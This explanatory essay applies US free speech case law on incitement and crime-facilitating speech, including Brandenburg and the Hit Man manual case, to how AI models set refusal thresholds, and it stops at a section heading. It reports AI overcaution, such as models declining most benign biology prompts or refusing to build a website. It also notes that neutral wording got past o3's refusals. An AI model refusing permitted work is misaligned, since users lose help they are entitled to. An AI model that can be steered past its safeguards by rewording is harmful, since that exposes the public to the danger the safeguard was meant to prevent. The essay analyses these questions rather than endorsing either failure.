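# Using free speech case law to decide when AI models should refuse dangerous instructions

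## What a refusal threshold is and what free speech law regulates

A refusal is a reply in which an AI model declines to do what its user asked. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their chatbots to refuse certain requests because an answer might help someone commit a crime or hurt people. For more than a century, American courts have had to decide when the government may punish a person whose words helped or encouraged somebody else to break the law. Their decisions cover political speeches, a murder manual, weapon designs and social media sites. AI developers now face a similar question about every kind of request their models receive.

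### One message, many senders

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a common type of door lock without the key. A novelist might ask to get a scene right, a student out of curiosity, and a burglar to break into a house. If their messages are identical and nothing earlier in the conversations distinguishes the senders, the model has no basis for treating them differently. So a developer that trains a model to answer or decline the request is setting a policy for everyone who might send it.

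The refusal threshold is the point at which a model declines all or part of a request because of the harm an answer could do. It can change quickly. In *When The AI Says To Kill*, the journalist Jess McHugh describes asking ChatGPT in April 2026 how a hired killer might avoid police detection. ChatGPT answered immediately, but when McHugh tried again in July, it refused every version of the question. McHugh was researching an article, so the July refusals hindered a lawful user, though they might also have hindered a would-be killer.

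Over-refusal means declining a request whose answer would have done more good than harm. Simple arithmetic makes the definition clearer. Let *p* be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, *H* the extra harm each of them would do because of it, and *B* the benefit to each of the other senders. A full answer does net good when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*.

If one sender in a thousand is a burglar, refusing makes sense only if that burglar's extra harm is more than 999 times an ordinary sender's benefit. This seems unlikely for the lock-picking request, since *H* counts only harm the burglar could not have done without the answer, and books on lock-picking are easy to buy. For a request about spreading a lethal disease, *H* could be so large that a far smaller *p* would justify refusing. Nobody knows *p* or *H* precisely, so the formula is only a way to organize guesses about them.

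Researchers usually rely on a proxy they can count, the share of harmless-looking prompts that a model declines. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. One model declined to build a website because it would feature debatable content. The audit also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032), so models that declined more harmless prompts did not tend to comply less with harmful ones. With only 21 models, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but a strong one is unlikely.

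Refusal thresholds can differ a lot even within one company. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on biology research prompts. Of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 refused prompts the paper classed as benign 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41.7% of the time. Each figure comes from only 12 prompts, each asked five times. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time across the whole set of prompts, including risky ones.

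### Dual-use information

The lock question is awkward because its answer is dual-use information, which has both lawful and criminal uses. The law professor Eugene Volokh's 2005 article *Crime-Facilitating Speech* adapted the term from arms control, where it covers products with both military and civilian uses. Volokh's examples include lock-picking manuals, articles about software security flaws, and thrillers that describe crimes accurately for realism. People can lawfully use such material to protect themselves, judge public policy, entertain themselves, or satisfy their curiosity.

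Distributors of dual-use material usually can't tell which customers will misuse it, so a ban stops the good uses along with the bad, and permission allows both. But Volokh also points out that information can become single-use in practice, either because it has almost no lawful use or because the speaker knows that the particular listener plans a crime. For example, the same facts about locks can be dual-use in a library book and single-use when told to someone who has just described the house he plans to rob.

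### The range of possible responses

A model's choice is wider than yes or no. It could respond to the lock question in any of these ways:

- A full answer explains the technique step by step.
- A general answer explains why cheap locks are weak and what kinds of attack exist, without a procedure.
- An answer with safety information only covers which locks resist attack and how to notice tampering.
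- A refusal declines to help, preferably with a reason and a pointer to something useful, such as a locksmith.

OpenAI used to train its models to make something much closer to a yes-or-no choice. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why the company changed course. They gave o3, an older OpenAI model, two requests for the same hazardous technical details, one neutral in tone and one that sounded slightly more like a plan. The model answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. A person with bad intentions could therefore get the information just by wording the request neutrally.

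Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades what the model says instead of what the user seems to want. In the final stage of training, each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. Even a very useful reply gets no reward if it seriously breaks the safety policy, because *s* is then 0. A refusal can still get a high reward, because *h* also counts clear reasons and constructive alternatives. In tests on about 9,000 prompts, Yuan and colleagues found that this training made replies to dual-use requests safer, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the models more helpful.

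A general answer can be unsafe even though it leaves out the procedure. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same while its apparent purpose changes from benign to ambiguous to malicious. On the ambiguous prompts, an AI grader judged 58% of the general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct ones. Apparently, an outline of mechanisms and weak points can be useful to a criminal even without the steps. The figure fell to 19% when the model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, which is close to giving only safety information. The comparison isn't clean, because models may give general answers to the very requests that are most dangerous.

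Uppaal and colleagues also tried five wordings of each ambiguous request. For about a quarter of the requests, some wordings drew a safe reply and others an unsafe one. A real model's threshold is therefore a range rather than a sharp line, and models will apply even a good refusal rule imperfectly.

### What the First Amendment limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power over speech. It does not bind private companies, so a newspaper can reject an article, and OpenAI can have ChatGPT refuse a question, without violating anyone's First Amendment rights.

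The limit also applies to lawsuits between private parties, because a court is part of the government. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). In March 1960 the *Times* ran a full-page advertisement appealing for money for the civil rights movement and for Martin Luther King Jr.'s legal defense. It contained mistakes, such as the claim that the police had arrested King seven times, when the true number was four. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel, which is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A jury awarded him $500,000, even though the advertisement did not name him, only about 35 copies of the paper had gone to Montgomery County, and he made no effort to prove any financial loss.

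Alabama's highest court upheld the award, reasoning in part that the Constitution restrains the state and not private parties. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because Alabama's courts had applied state law to punish speech, which is an exercise of state power whether the penalty is a fine or damages. The justices held that a public official who sues over criticism of his official conduct must prove "actual malice". This means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require spite.

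The First Amendment can matter when a victim's family sues a publisher, and perhaps when it sues an AI company, though whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is in dispute. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the free speech group FIRE, Tyler Tone (2026) cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Tone argues that broad liability would lead developers to close off whole subjects, since they cannot review each output in advance as a newspaper can review each sentence. This is an advocate's prediction, made without measurements. The incentive does look lopsided, though, because a person hurt after a chatbot's answer can sue, while a novelist who gets a refusal has hardly any legal claim, so a developer that thought only about lawsuits would probably refuse too often.

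Most speech is protected, including much that is offensive or mistaken. The few unprotected categories include obscenity and incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Speech that is an integral part of a crime is also unprotected, as Tone acknowledges, so the First Amendment doesn't protect a person who coaches a bank robber through a particular robbery. Libel is unprotected too, but Joseph Fornieri, in *New York Times Company v. Sullivan*, notes that the actual malice rule makes it very difficult for public officials to win damages from their critics.

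Free speech law has not settled how to treat dangerous how-to information. When Volokh surveyed the law in 2005, the Supreme Court had never squarely decided when the government may punish crime-facilitating speech, and lower courts had reached inconsistent results. Crime-facilitating speech makes a crime easier to commit, whether or not it urges anyone to commit it. Most of the requests that worry AI developers are for this kind of speech. For example, someone who already wants to commit a burglary may ask how to break in.

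### Four states of mind

Legal responsibility often depends on a person's state of mind. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), a case about prison sentences for repeat violent offenders, Justice Elena Kagan set out four such states in descending order of blame. A person acts with purpose when he consciously desires a result, and with knowledge when he is aware that the result is practically certain to follow, whether or not he wants it. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when he should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Recklessness and negligence also require conduct that departs grossly from accepted standards.

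Kagan's own illustrations, in FindLaw's text of the opinion, involve cars, and driving examples can show all four mental states. A driver who steers at a neighbor because he wants to hit him acts with purpose. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and keeps going acts with knowledge, even if he would have preferred a clear road. Someone who speeds through a crowded area, aware of the danger but hoping to miss everyone, is reckless, even if the chance of hitting anybody is far below 50%. A driver who speeds through the same area without noticing the crowd, when he plainly should have, is negligent. Civil courts usually require less than this to find negligence. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that a breach of it caused the injury.

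The actual malice standard in *Sullivan* fits on this scale because it covers knowledge and recklessness. Nobody at the *Times* had checked the advertisement against the paper's own news stories, but the Court held that this carelessness alone was not enough to prove actual malice.

Knowledge is the hardest of the four to apply to anyone with a large audience. The publisher of a chemistry textbook can be practically certain that some reader will misuse it, without having a reason to suspect any particular reader. A chatbot developer with hundreds of millions of users is in the same position. Volokh warns that if being certain that someone in the audience will misuse the material counted as knowledge, newspapers could lose protection for articles that mention copyright-infringing websites, and so could academics who write about computer security bugs.

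### Legal tests as guides to refusals

Courts decide when the government may punish speech, but what an AI product says is up to its developer. OpenAI, for example, publishes its own rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its "formal framework for model behavior". In the version dated October 27, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to follow users' and developers' instructions except in specific categories that OpenAI, rather than a court, defined as requiring a refusal or a safe completion.

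The gap between having a right to speak and being right to speak exists for human authors as well. Volokh sets aside the ethical question of when a speaker should hold back, and remarks that someone might have a constitutional right to say a thing and still decide that the harm outweighs the benefit. A legal test can therefore guide a refusal rule without dictating it. A book may lawfully teach lock-picking, and a developer may still prefer that its model not teach it to a user who has just mentioned a neighbor's vacation. Whether companies should borrow the courts' tests at all is open to argument, but the cases do raise three questions that a developer can ask about any answer:

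- What does the speaker intend or know?
- How likely is harm, and how soon would it come?
- How grave would the harm be?

Volokh considers versions of all three as ways to separate protected from unprotected speech, and finds that the line between intending a crime and merely knowing that one will follow is less useful than it first appears. His proposed rule still relies on knowledge, but only when the speaker knows that a few particular listeners are likely to use the information for crime. It also makes an exception for harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if the information has valuable lawful uses. The arithmetic of over-refusal already includes likelihood, as *p*, and gravity, as *H*. It has no separate term for the speaker's state of mind, which matters to a court because the court also decides whether someone deserves blame.

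## Brandenburg v. Ohio: the test for speech that urges crime

The American test for incitement comes from a case about a rally of the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group. In June 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader in Ohio, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a meeting on a farm. The footage shows twelve hooded figures, some carrying guns, burning a large wooden cross. In a short speech, Brandenburg said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". He also said that 400,000 people would march on Congress on July 4. Only the participants and the journalists were present.

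Ohio prosecuted Brandenburg under a 1919 law against "criminal syndicalism". The law made it a crime to advocate violence or sabotage as a way to achieve political reform, or to meet with a group formed to teach such ideas. The trial court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the law punished "mere advocacy", and neither the indictment nor the trial judge's instructions had narrowed it to anything more dangerous. The Court said almost nothing about whether anyone was likely to act on the speech, so it announced a test without showing in much detail how to apply it.

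Eleanor Holmes Norton, a young black woman who later served in Congress, was one of Brandenburg's lawyers. Sykes (2019) reports in *In Defense of Brandenburg* that she explained her role by saying civil rights activists and the left were the main users of free speech law, so a win for a racist client protected them too. Sykes, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, which took the case, had previously worked in African countries that give advocacy of illegal conduct much less protection. In Uganda, for example, the government refused to register gay rights groups because their aims conflicted with existing law.

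### The elements of the test

Under *Brandenburg*, a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action". It must also be "likely to incite or produce such action". Sykes breaks this into three requirements, and the government has to prove all of them:

- Intent: the speaker means unlawful action to happen.
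- Imminence: the action would come very soon.
- Likelihood: the audience would probably do it.

A man who shouts "smash the windows" at an angry crowd outside a shop probably meets all three requirements of intent, imminence and likelihood. If he shouts it at two bored commuters, they are unlikely to act on it. A radio reporter who repeats his words live, within earshot of the crowd, might make a riot more likely without intending one. If the man instead tells the crowd that shops like this one will have to burn some day, he isn't urging imminent crime.

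The *Brandenburg* test doesn't consider how bad the crime would be, but an older test did. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), a case about teaching Communist doctrine, the Court upheld the convictions after asking whether the "gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified restricting the speech. This is close to *pH*, probability times harm, in the arithmetic of over-refusal. In a separate opinion in *Brandenburg*, Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the threats in *Dennis* and earlier cases were "often loud but always puny", and were made serious only by judges too attached to the status quo. His criticism applies to developers too, because anyone frightened enough of an outcome can pick an *H* that justifies refusing almost anything.

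In *Brandenburg*, the U.S. Supreme Court also quoted an earlier decision to distinguish the abstract teaching that violence is morally right, or even necessary, from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action". A pamphlet arguing that tyrants deserve to die is abstract teaching, while drilling a militia for a raid on a police station is preparation. The drilling is preparation even if the raid is a year away, so it is hard to say how this distinction fits with the imminence requirement. In an earlier case, *Scales v. United States* (1961), part of the evidence against Scales, a Communist Party member, was that he had helped organize training schools where students learned how to kill a person with a pencil. But as Volokh points out, the justices treated this as a sign that he advocated concrete action, and set no general rule for teaching people how to commit crimes.

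### Why the danger has to be imminent

The reason for the imminence requirement comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's opinion in *Whitney v. California* (1927). The Court upheld Charlotte Whitney's conviction under California's syndicalism law. Brandeis agreed with the result, but Fornieri, in *Whitney v. California*, notes that some readers find his opinion more like a dissent. Brandeis argued that if there is time to expose a speaker's errors through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence", and that only an emergency could justify repression. In the excerpt in First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks*, he adds that even an imminent danger is not enough unless the feared harm is relatively serious. *Brandenburg* overruled *Whitney* and made imminence part of the test, but did not mention seriousness.

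Brandeis's argument depends on the fact that advocacy does harm by persuading people. If a speech urges a riot, other speakers can persuade the audience otherwise if they have an hour or a week to do it, and people also calm down by themselves. Neither can help when the crowd is already moving.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the requirement strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). In May 1970, 100 to 150 antiwar demonstrators blocked a street at Indiana University, and the sheriff and his deputies cleared it by walking through them. Gregory Hess, standing at the side, said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later" or "again". The sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct. Two witnesses testified that Hess was facing the crowd but did not seem to be addressing anyone in particular or urging people back into the street.

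The justices reversed the conviction. They said Hess had at worst advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time" and might even have been calling for moderation in the present. They also found no evidence that he intended to cause imminent disorder, and no reasonable way to infer it from his words. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for three dissenters, thought the majority had preferred its own reading of the facts to the trial court's. He argued that a man who says such a thing loudly to a crowd that has just confronted the police might well mean it as an exhortation, and that "later" might mean in a few minutes. Rehnquist had a point that the record could settle little. The disagreement shows that judges can divide over whether a sentence was a call to act now, even with a known speaker, a known crowd and eyewitnesses.

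*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) involved much stronger language. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants in 1966. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co*, the civil rights leader Charles Evers organized the boycott and allegedly threatened violence against people who broke it. The merchants sued for their losses. The Supreme Court held that *Brandenburg* protected Evers's speeches, and noted that almost all of the violence in the case happened weeks or months after the speech in question. FIRE's *In defense of fiery words* quotes the Court as saying that an advocate "must be free to stimulate his audience with spontaneous and emotional appeals".

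The boycott's organizers also publicized the names of people who kept shopping at the stores. Volokh notes that the Court protected this too, although attackers had already hurt some shoppers and the list could help them find more. Such a list is crime-facilitating speech rather than incitement, so this part of the case is closer to the requests that worry AI developers.

### Incitement compared with threats

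The U.S. Supreme Court's most recent explanation of the intent requirement is in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Some implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and canceled performances. A Colorado jury convicted him under a rule that required proof only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Court held that the state also had to prove that Counterman was at least reckless about whether his messages would come across as threats of violence.

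Incitement requires more than recklessness. Justice Kagan's majority opinion describes the standard as specific intent, "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge". This is because legitimate political advocacy can lie "a hair's-breadth away from incitement", according to the official summary of the case. A protest leader who knows that some listeners are angry risks violence whenever he speaks forcefully. If recklessness were enough to convict him, he might tone down his speeches or cancel them. Threats of violence against a particular person are seldom so close to valuable speech.

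Kagan's opinion, as published by FindLaw, also makes a concession that matters for AI, which is that incitement can do harm even when a "clueless speaker" doesn't grasp what his words mean or what they will cause. The law requires intent anyway, because people who fear punishment for misjudging their own words will avoid saying lawful things. The intent requirement exists partly to protect these other speakers, and it prevents some convictions of people whose speech was dangerous.

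### Does the test fit instructions?

Brandeis's remedy of more speech works badly against instructions. He wanted time to expose "falsehood and fallacies", but a method of breaking into a house is dangerous because it is correct, and articles condemning burglary will not stop it from working. Time does help in some cases by letting people remove the opportunity, as when a company learns of a flaw in its software and repairs it before most criminals exploit it. But many dangerous methods have no such fix.

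Volokh also argues that there is little reason to apply the imminence requirement to crime-facilitating speech. The usual reason for the requirement is that urging immediate crime is especially dangerous, because listeners may act in the heat of passion. Instructions, however, appeal mostly to people who plan ahead. Telling someone how to build a sophisticated bomb is at least as dangerous months before the attack as the day before, and arguably more so, since the bomber has time to gather materials and practice. Volokh allows for exceptions, such as a password that changes every few days, but considers them unusual.

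Justice John Paul Stevens took a similar view in 2002. Arizona had convicted Jerry Dean McCoy, a former gang leader, for advising gang members on how to enforce discipline and keep members loyal. Two federal courts overturned the conviction on free speech grounds, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. Stevens agreed with that decision but wrote separately that it did not endorse the lower courts' reasoning. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Stewart v. McCoy* quotes his remark that requiring imminence is justified for mere advocacy, but not necessarily for speech that "performs a teaching function". He wrote only for himself, so his opinion is not binding.

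The appeals court in McCoy's case had applied *Brandenburg* to advice, as it had done earlier for speech that helped people evade taxes. A federal trial court also used the test to protect a manual for contract killers, but a higher court reversed it. A serious argument for these rulings is that without the imminence requirement, too much ordinary information becomes punishable. Chemistry textbooks describe explosives, novels describe subtle poisonings, and newspapers name witnesses to crimes. All of these can help someone commit a violent crime "at some indefinite future time," the phrase the Supreme Court used in ruling for Hess.

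Volokh shares this worry. He expects that once courts allowed bans on bomb-making information, they would find it hard to reject bans on information about making drugs, then about breaking into banks or computers, and eventually about evading taxes. He would accept a slightly higher risk of homicide to protect free speech. But he would replace the imminence requirement with three narrow conditions, which depend on the listener, the lawful uses of the information and the scale of the harm.

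So the disagreement is mostly about whether another limit could replace imminence. Imminence seems a poor limit for instructions. It protects a chemistry textbook only because readers rarely use one to cause harm right away, and it would equally protect a detailed plan for an attack next spring if the author presented it as advice. Keeping a crude limit may still be safer for courts than inventing a better one, because a court's mistake becomes a precedent and can send people to prison. A developer can test a rule and change it a month later if it turns out badly. But developers also have to worry about textbook material, because a model that refuses everything a criminal might someday find useful will refuse many chemistry students.

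Some speech also falls outside the *Brandenburg* test because the speaker is using it to take part in a crime. In *Words We Fear*, VanLandingham (2019) distinguishes praise of terrorism, which the First Amendment largely protects, from speech used to solicit, plot or direct an attack, which it does not protect. A person who directs an attack is taking part in it, so the speech is unprotected even if the attack is weeks away.

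### Which requests resemble incitement

Most dangerous requests to a chatbot ask for information, and *Brandenburg* has little to say about them. A few do resemble incitement:

- A user writes that he is parked outside his brother's house with a gun and wants to hear that he is right to go in.
- A user wants a message to send to an angry crowd outside a courthouse, telling it to storm the building.

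In the parked car, the model would be speaking to the user, while at the courthouse the user would be the speaker and the model would be writing his script. Both requests involve someone who could act within minutes, and the words could be what leads that person to act. A developer can reasonably have its models decline both, even though neither asks for technical information.

Many requests that mention violence are for abstract teaching, fiction, history or strong rhetoric rather than incitement. A student might ask for a summary of Brandenburg's speech, a novelist for a revolutionary's address to his followers, and a philosopher for the best case that sabotage is sometimes justified. A union organizer might want a furious speech for a legal picket. A model that declines these requests because of their vocabulary repeats the mistake in Ohio's law.

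The hard cases are in between, such as a social media post that calls for violence against a group but names no time or place. *Brandenburg* would probably protect a person who posted it. A developer can still decline to have its model write it, just as Facebook could ban posts that glorify violence even though, as VanLandingham notes, they are lawful. She objects to members of Congress pressing companies to remove speech that Congress could not ban itself, and the same objection would apply if officials pressed AI developers to make their models refuse such requests.

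Imminence is also harder to judge for written text. Sykes asks what intent, likelihood and imminence mean for a tweet, since its readers are scattered and may see it at different times. Drafts are even harder to judge, because a user can ask for a call to riot when nothing is happening and keep it until a crowd gathers. For writing requests, what the text tells people to do is therefore probably a better guide than whether anything is about to happen when the user asks.

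### What can stand in for intent

The *Brandenburg* test requires that the speaker intend lawless action. Whether an AI model intends anything is disputed, and a refusal rule should not depend on the answer. At least three things could replace intent.

One is the developer's purpose, which is the closest match to the law because the developer is a legal person that can be sued. But developers do not want riots, so a test based on their purpose would approve almost every reply and be nearly useless for sorting requests.

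Another is the user's purpose, as far as the conversation reveals it. The man in the car has said what he is considering, and it would be absurd to ignore that. But users can lie or leave things out, and with OpenAI's o3, neutral wording was enough to get around a rule based on apparent purpose.

The last is the meaning of the reply itself. *Hess* offers some support for this, because the justices considered what could be inferred about Hess's intent from "the import of the language". A developer could ask whether a reasonable reader would take the reply as urging a particular person or group to commit a crime now. This works fairly well for incitement, where the harm comes from urging that is visible in the text. It works much less well for instructions, because a neutral list of steps reads the same whether the user is a locksmith or a burglar.

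A reasonable-reader test is also the kind of standard the Court rejected in *Counterman*, because it would punish people who did not understand how their words would sound and frighten others into silence. This objection is much weaker for refusals, since a refusal does not punish the user. However, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in a separate opinion that jurors' sense of what is threatening depends on their background, that outsiders may misread the language of religious and cultural minorities, and that a teenager could go to prison for sending violent song lyrics. A model that judges language by how alarming it looks could make the same errors across millions of conversations. The reasonable reader therefore has to be someone who knows the genre and the context.

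### Signs of imminence in a conversation

A user may mention a weapon in his hand, a person in the next room, or a plan for tonight. These details matter for the reason Brandeis gave, that there may be no time for anyone else to talk the user out of acting. In a private chat, the model's reply may be the only other speech he encounters before he acts, and a bare refusal wastes the chance to dissuade him. For the man in the car, a better reply would decline to encourage him, argue against going in, and urge him to drive away and call someone.

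The absence of such signs is much weaker evidence than their presence. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people send the same request and 100 of them are planning a crime. Suppose also that 20 of the planners mention something that suggests they are about to act, and that 100 of the other 999,900 people do too, because they are joking or writing fiction. Then 20 of the 120 people who show the sign are planners, or one in six. Among everyone who sent the request, the figure is one in 10,000, so the sign raises the probability more than a thousandfold.

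Among the users who show no sign of imminence, 80 out of 999,880 are planners, or about one in 12,500. That is only slightly lower than the original one in 10,000. Someone preparing a crime for next month has no urgency to reveal, and a careful planner would hide any urgency. A model that declined only when it saw signs of imminence would answer 80 of the 100 planners.

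## The Hit Man manual and other how-to publishers sued for harm

On the night of March 3, 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's ex-husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry because he would receive about $2 million if Mildred and Trevor both died. The money came from a settlement for injuries that had left Trevor paralyzed. In January 1992 Perry had ordered two books from Paladin Enterprises, a mail-order publisher. One was about making gun silencers, and the other was *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a 130-page guide to contract killing.

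The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Aiding and abetting means helping another person commit a crime or civil wrong, with a culpable state of mind. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on the suit, Judge Michael Luttig lists more than a dozen matches between the manual's advice and Perry's actions, from how Perry found his client to how he got rid of evidence.

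Paladin won at first. The trial judge, Alexander Williams, dismissed the suit in August 1996, partly because he thought the *Brandenburg* test protected the book. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Appellate court reverses dismissal of 'hit man manual' case* (1997), Williams held that Paladin could be liable only if it had intended Perry to buy the book and commit the murders immediately. Perry had waited more than a year, and although Williams called the book "morally repugnant", he found nothing in it that amounted to a command to kill at once.

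The Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from Maryland and four nearby states, reversed him in November 1997 and sent the case back for trial. In May 1999, shortly before the trial was due to start, Paladin settled with the families for several million dollars and agreed to stop selling *Hit Man*, so no jury decided whether Paladin was liable.

### What Paladin conceded

Paladin had asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case before trial because one side must win as a matter of law. The two sides signed a joint statement of facts so that the court could decide the First Amendment question without factual disputes. Paladin agreed that its marketing was intended to attract and assist criminals, and that it knew and intended that criminals would use *Hit Man*, "upon receipt", to plan and carry out murder for hire. It even agreed that it had assisted Perry in these murders by selling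 him the books.

Paladin admitted all this only for the purposes of the motion and reserved the right to contest it at trial. The concessions look like a gamble that the First Amendment protected even a publisher that meant to help murderers. If it did, Paladin would win without a trial over its actual intent.

The families conceded in turn that Paladin also wanted to sell to novelists, police officers, criminologists, people who read about crime for fun, and people who fantasize about crimes they never commit. Both sides agreed that Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies and had known nothing specific about Perry's plans.

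Paladin later tried to soften its main concession by saying it had "intended" criminal use only in the sense that it knew some of its many buyers would be criminals. This would have turned an admission of purpose into an admission of knowledge. Williams accepted the explanation, but the Fourth Circuit held that one side could not rewrite a joint statement alone.

The concessions limit the ruling's reach. The appeals judges called the case "unique in the law" and decided that a publisher has no complete defense when it wants to help murderers. They did not decide that a publisher is liable whenever it knows that some readers will commit crimes. For manuals about activities that can be lawful, they assumed that such knowledge would not be enough for liability. A chatbot developer normally has only this general knowledge.

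However, Luttig also wrote that a jury could have found the necessary intent without the concessions, from the book and how Paladin sold it. This part of the opinion applies more broadly, because it would let a jury infer purpose from a publication that looks criminal enough. A later court could give it less weight, on the ground that the concessions were enough to decide the appeal.

### How the appeals court reasoned

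Luttig began by noting that people commit many crimes, such as blackmail, perjury and conspiracy, by using words. He traced the exception for speech that is integral to a crime to a 1949 Supreme Court decision, and noted that lower courts had applied it to instructions. One ruled in 1982 that a man who sold instructions by mail for making illegal drugs had no automatic First Amendment defense. Others upheld the convictions of tax protesters who showed audiences how to file false returns, even though the protesters had political motives. In a gambling case, the criminal assistance was a computer program for recording and analyzing bets.

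The Fourth Circuit concluded from these cases that aiding and abetting is conduct, even when a person does it by speaking or publishing, so the imminence requirement in *Brandenburg* doesn't apply. The judges accepted that the First Amendment might require proof of a more culpable state of mind than ordinary civil law does, especially when the speaker addresses a large and mixed audience. They didn't specify what that state of mind would be, because the specific purpose of assisting murder would satisfy any standard.

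This reasoning also bears on whether *Brandenburg* requires imminence for speech that prepares a group for violence. Luttig called the short opinion "elliptical" and allowed that the justices may have wanted to require it. If so, he argued, they meant the requirement only for advocacy, the kind of speech before them. Otherwise the opinion would have transformed criminal law by making prosecutors prove imminence whenever an accomplice helped by talking. Williams had treated "mere teaching" as protected, but the Supreme Court's phrase was "mere abstract teaching", which Luttig thought did not cover practical instruction.

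The court still had to decide whether a jury could find that Paladin had assisted, encouraged and intended the murders. Luttig based his view of assistance on the detail of the instructions, which he thought so complete that it was "as if the instructor were literally present". The chapters range from finding a client to handling the money and dealing with the police. Perry had followed so many of the instructions that a jury could conclude the matches were not a coincidence.

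*Hit Man* also urges readers on. It addresses them as "you" and answers each worry that might stop them, such as guilt, failure or arrest. Under Maryland law, encouraging a crime can count as abetting it, and Luttig also treated the encouragement as evidence of Paladin's intent. Paladin replied that the book was like a comic book and that nobody could take its promotion of murder seriously. The judges, who had read the book several times, found this "disturbingly disingenuous".

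Paladin's marketing supported the same conclusion. In its catalogue, Paladin promised to reveal how a professional killer avoids getting caught, then added "For academic study only!" The judges thought a jury could read the disclaimer as sarcasm meant to entice buyers. Bookstores generally did not carry *Hit Man*, so a buyer typically had to find an advertisement in a specialist magazine, send for the catalogue, and order by mail. The judges said a jury could infer from this that Paladin was in effect selling to a small, self-selected group already interested in killing.

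Finally, the judges doubted that the book had any real use except crime. Paladin suggested that it might inform the police or entertain law-abiding readers, but Luttig answered that a jury could reject these suggestions as too implausible.

Luttig wrote that the book's stated purpose, its promotion of murder, its marketing and its lack of lawful uses could prove intent "collectively, if perhaps not individually". This leaves unclear whether a publisher would be liable for an equally detailed manual with no encouragement and a plain catalogue entry. The opinion more clearly protects news reporters and nearly all novelists and filmmakers whose work a criminal copies, because they evidently have some other purpose.

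The court also left out of its ruling instructions for activities that are lawful in some circumstances, such as lock-picking. Volokh cites a 1982 case in which another appeals court refused to block manuals for making keys to certain locks from the serial number on the outside. But he also cites a 1996 Maryland ruling that the publisher of a how-to book on trademark infringement could be liable for helping infringers.

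### Criticisms of the ruling

Lee Levine, Paladin's lawyer, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the judges "didn't care for the book" and had let their view of it decide whether the First Amendment applied. His complaint has some merit. Luttig's disgust is obvious throughout his ruling, and people can easily overlook a legitimate purpose in a book they hate. But some of Luttig's reasons don't depend on taste. A jury can examine how a publisher advertised a book and described its own aims, whether or not the jurors liked the book.

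A more serious objection is that such a book has lawful readers. Volokh includes manuals on contract murder among his examples of crime-facilitating speech, and they too have lawful uses, such as satisfying curiosity. Paladin sold 13,000 copies, and the buyers can't mostly have been hit men. The idea that its customers were in effect only murderers and would-be murderers is therefore almost certainly wrong, whatever Paladin wanted.

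The book may still have done more harm than good. If Perry was the only buyer who killed anyone because of it, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million (roughly the figure US regulators use), the other 12,999 buyers would each have needed about $2,300 of benefit to balance the three deaths. If Perry would probably have killed the family anyway, and the book raised the chance by only ten percentage points, the figure falls to about $230. That still seems like a lot for a book that most people read out of curiosity, and many of them would have been nearly as happy with a less exact one.

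The suit may also have helped to spread the manual. The publicity gave people a reason to look for it, and others posted free copies online, so it remained available after the settlement ended Paladin's sales. A model's refusal causes no such publicity, but it achieves less when free copies exist, because a determined user may find the same text with a search engine.

The judges reprinted long passages from *Hit Man*, which anyone can now read on legal websites. They said they had left out parts of these passages "to minimize the danger to the public". This resembles a partial refusal, because they wanted readers to see what kind of book they were ruling on but tried to hold back some of what a killer could use.

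### Two publishers who won

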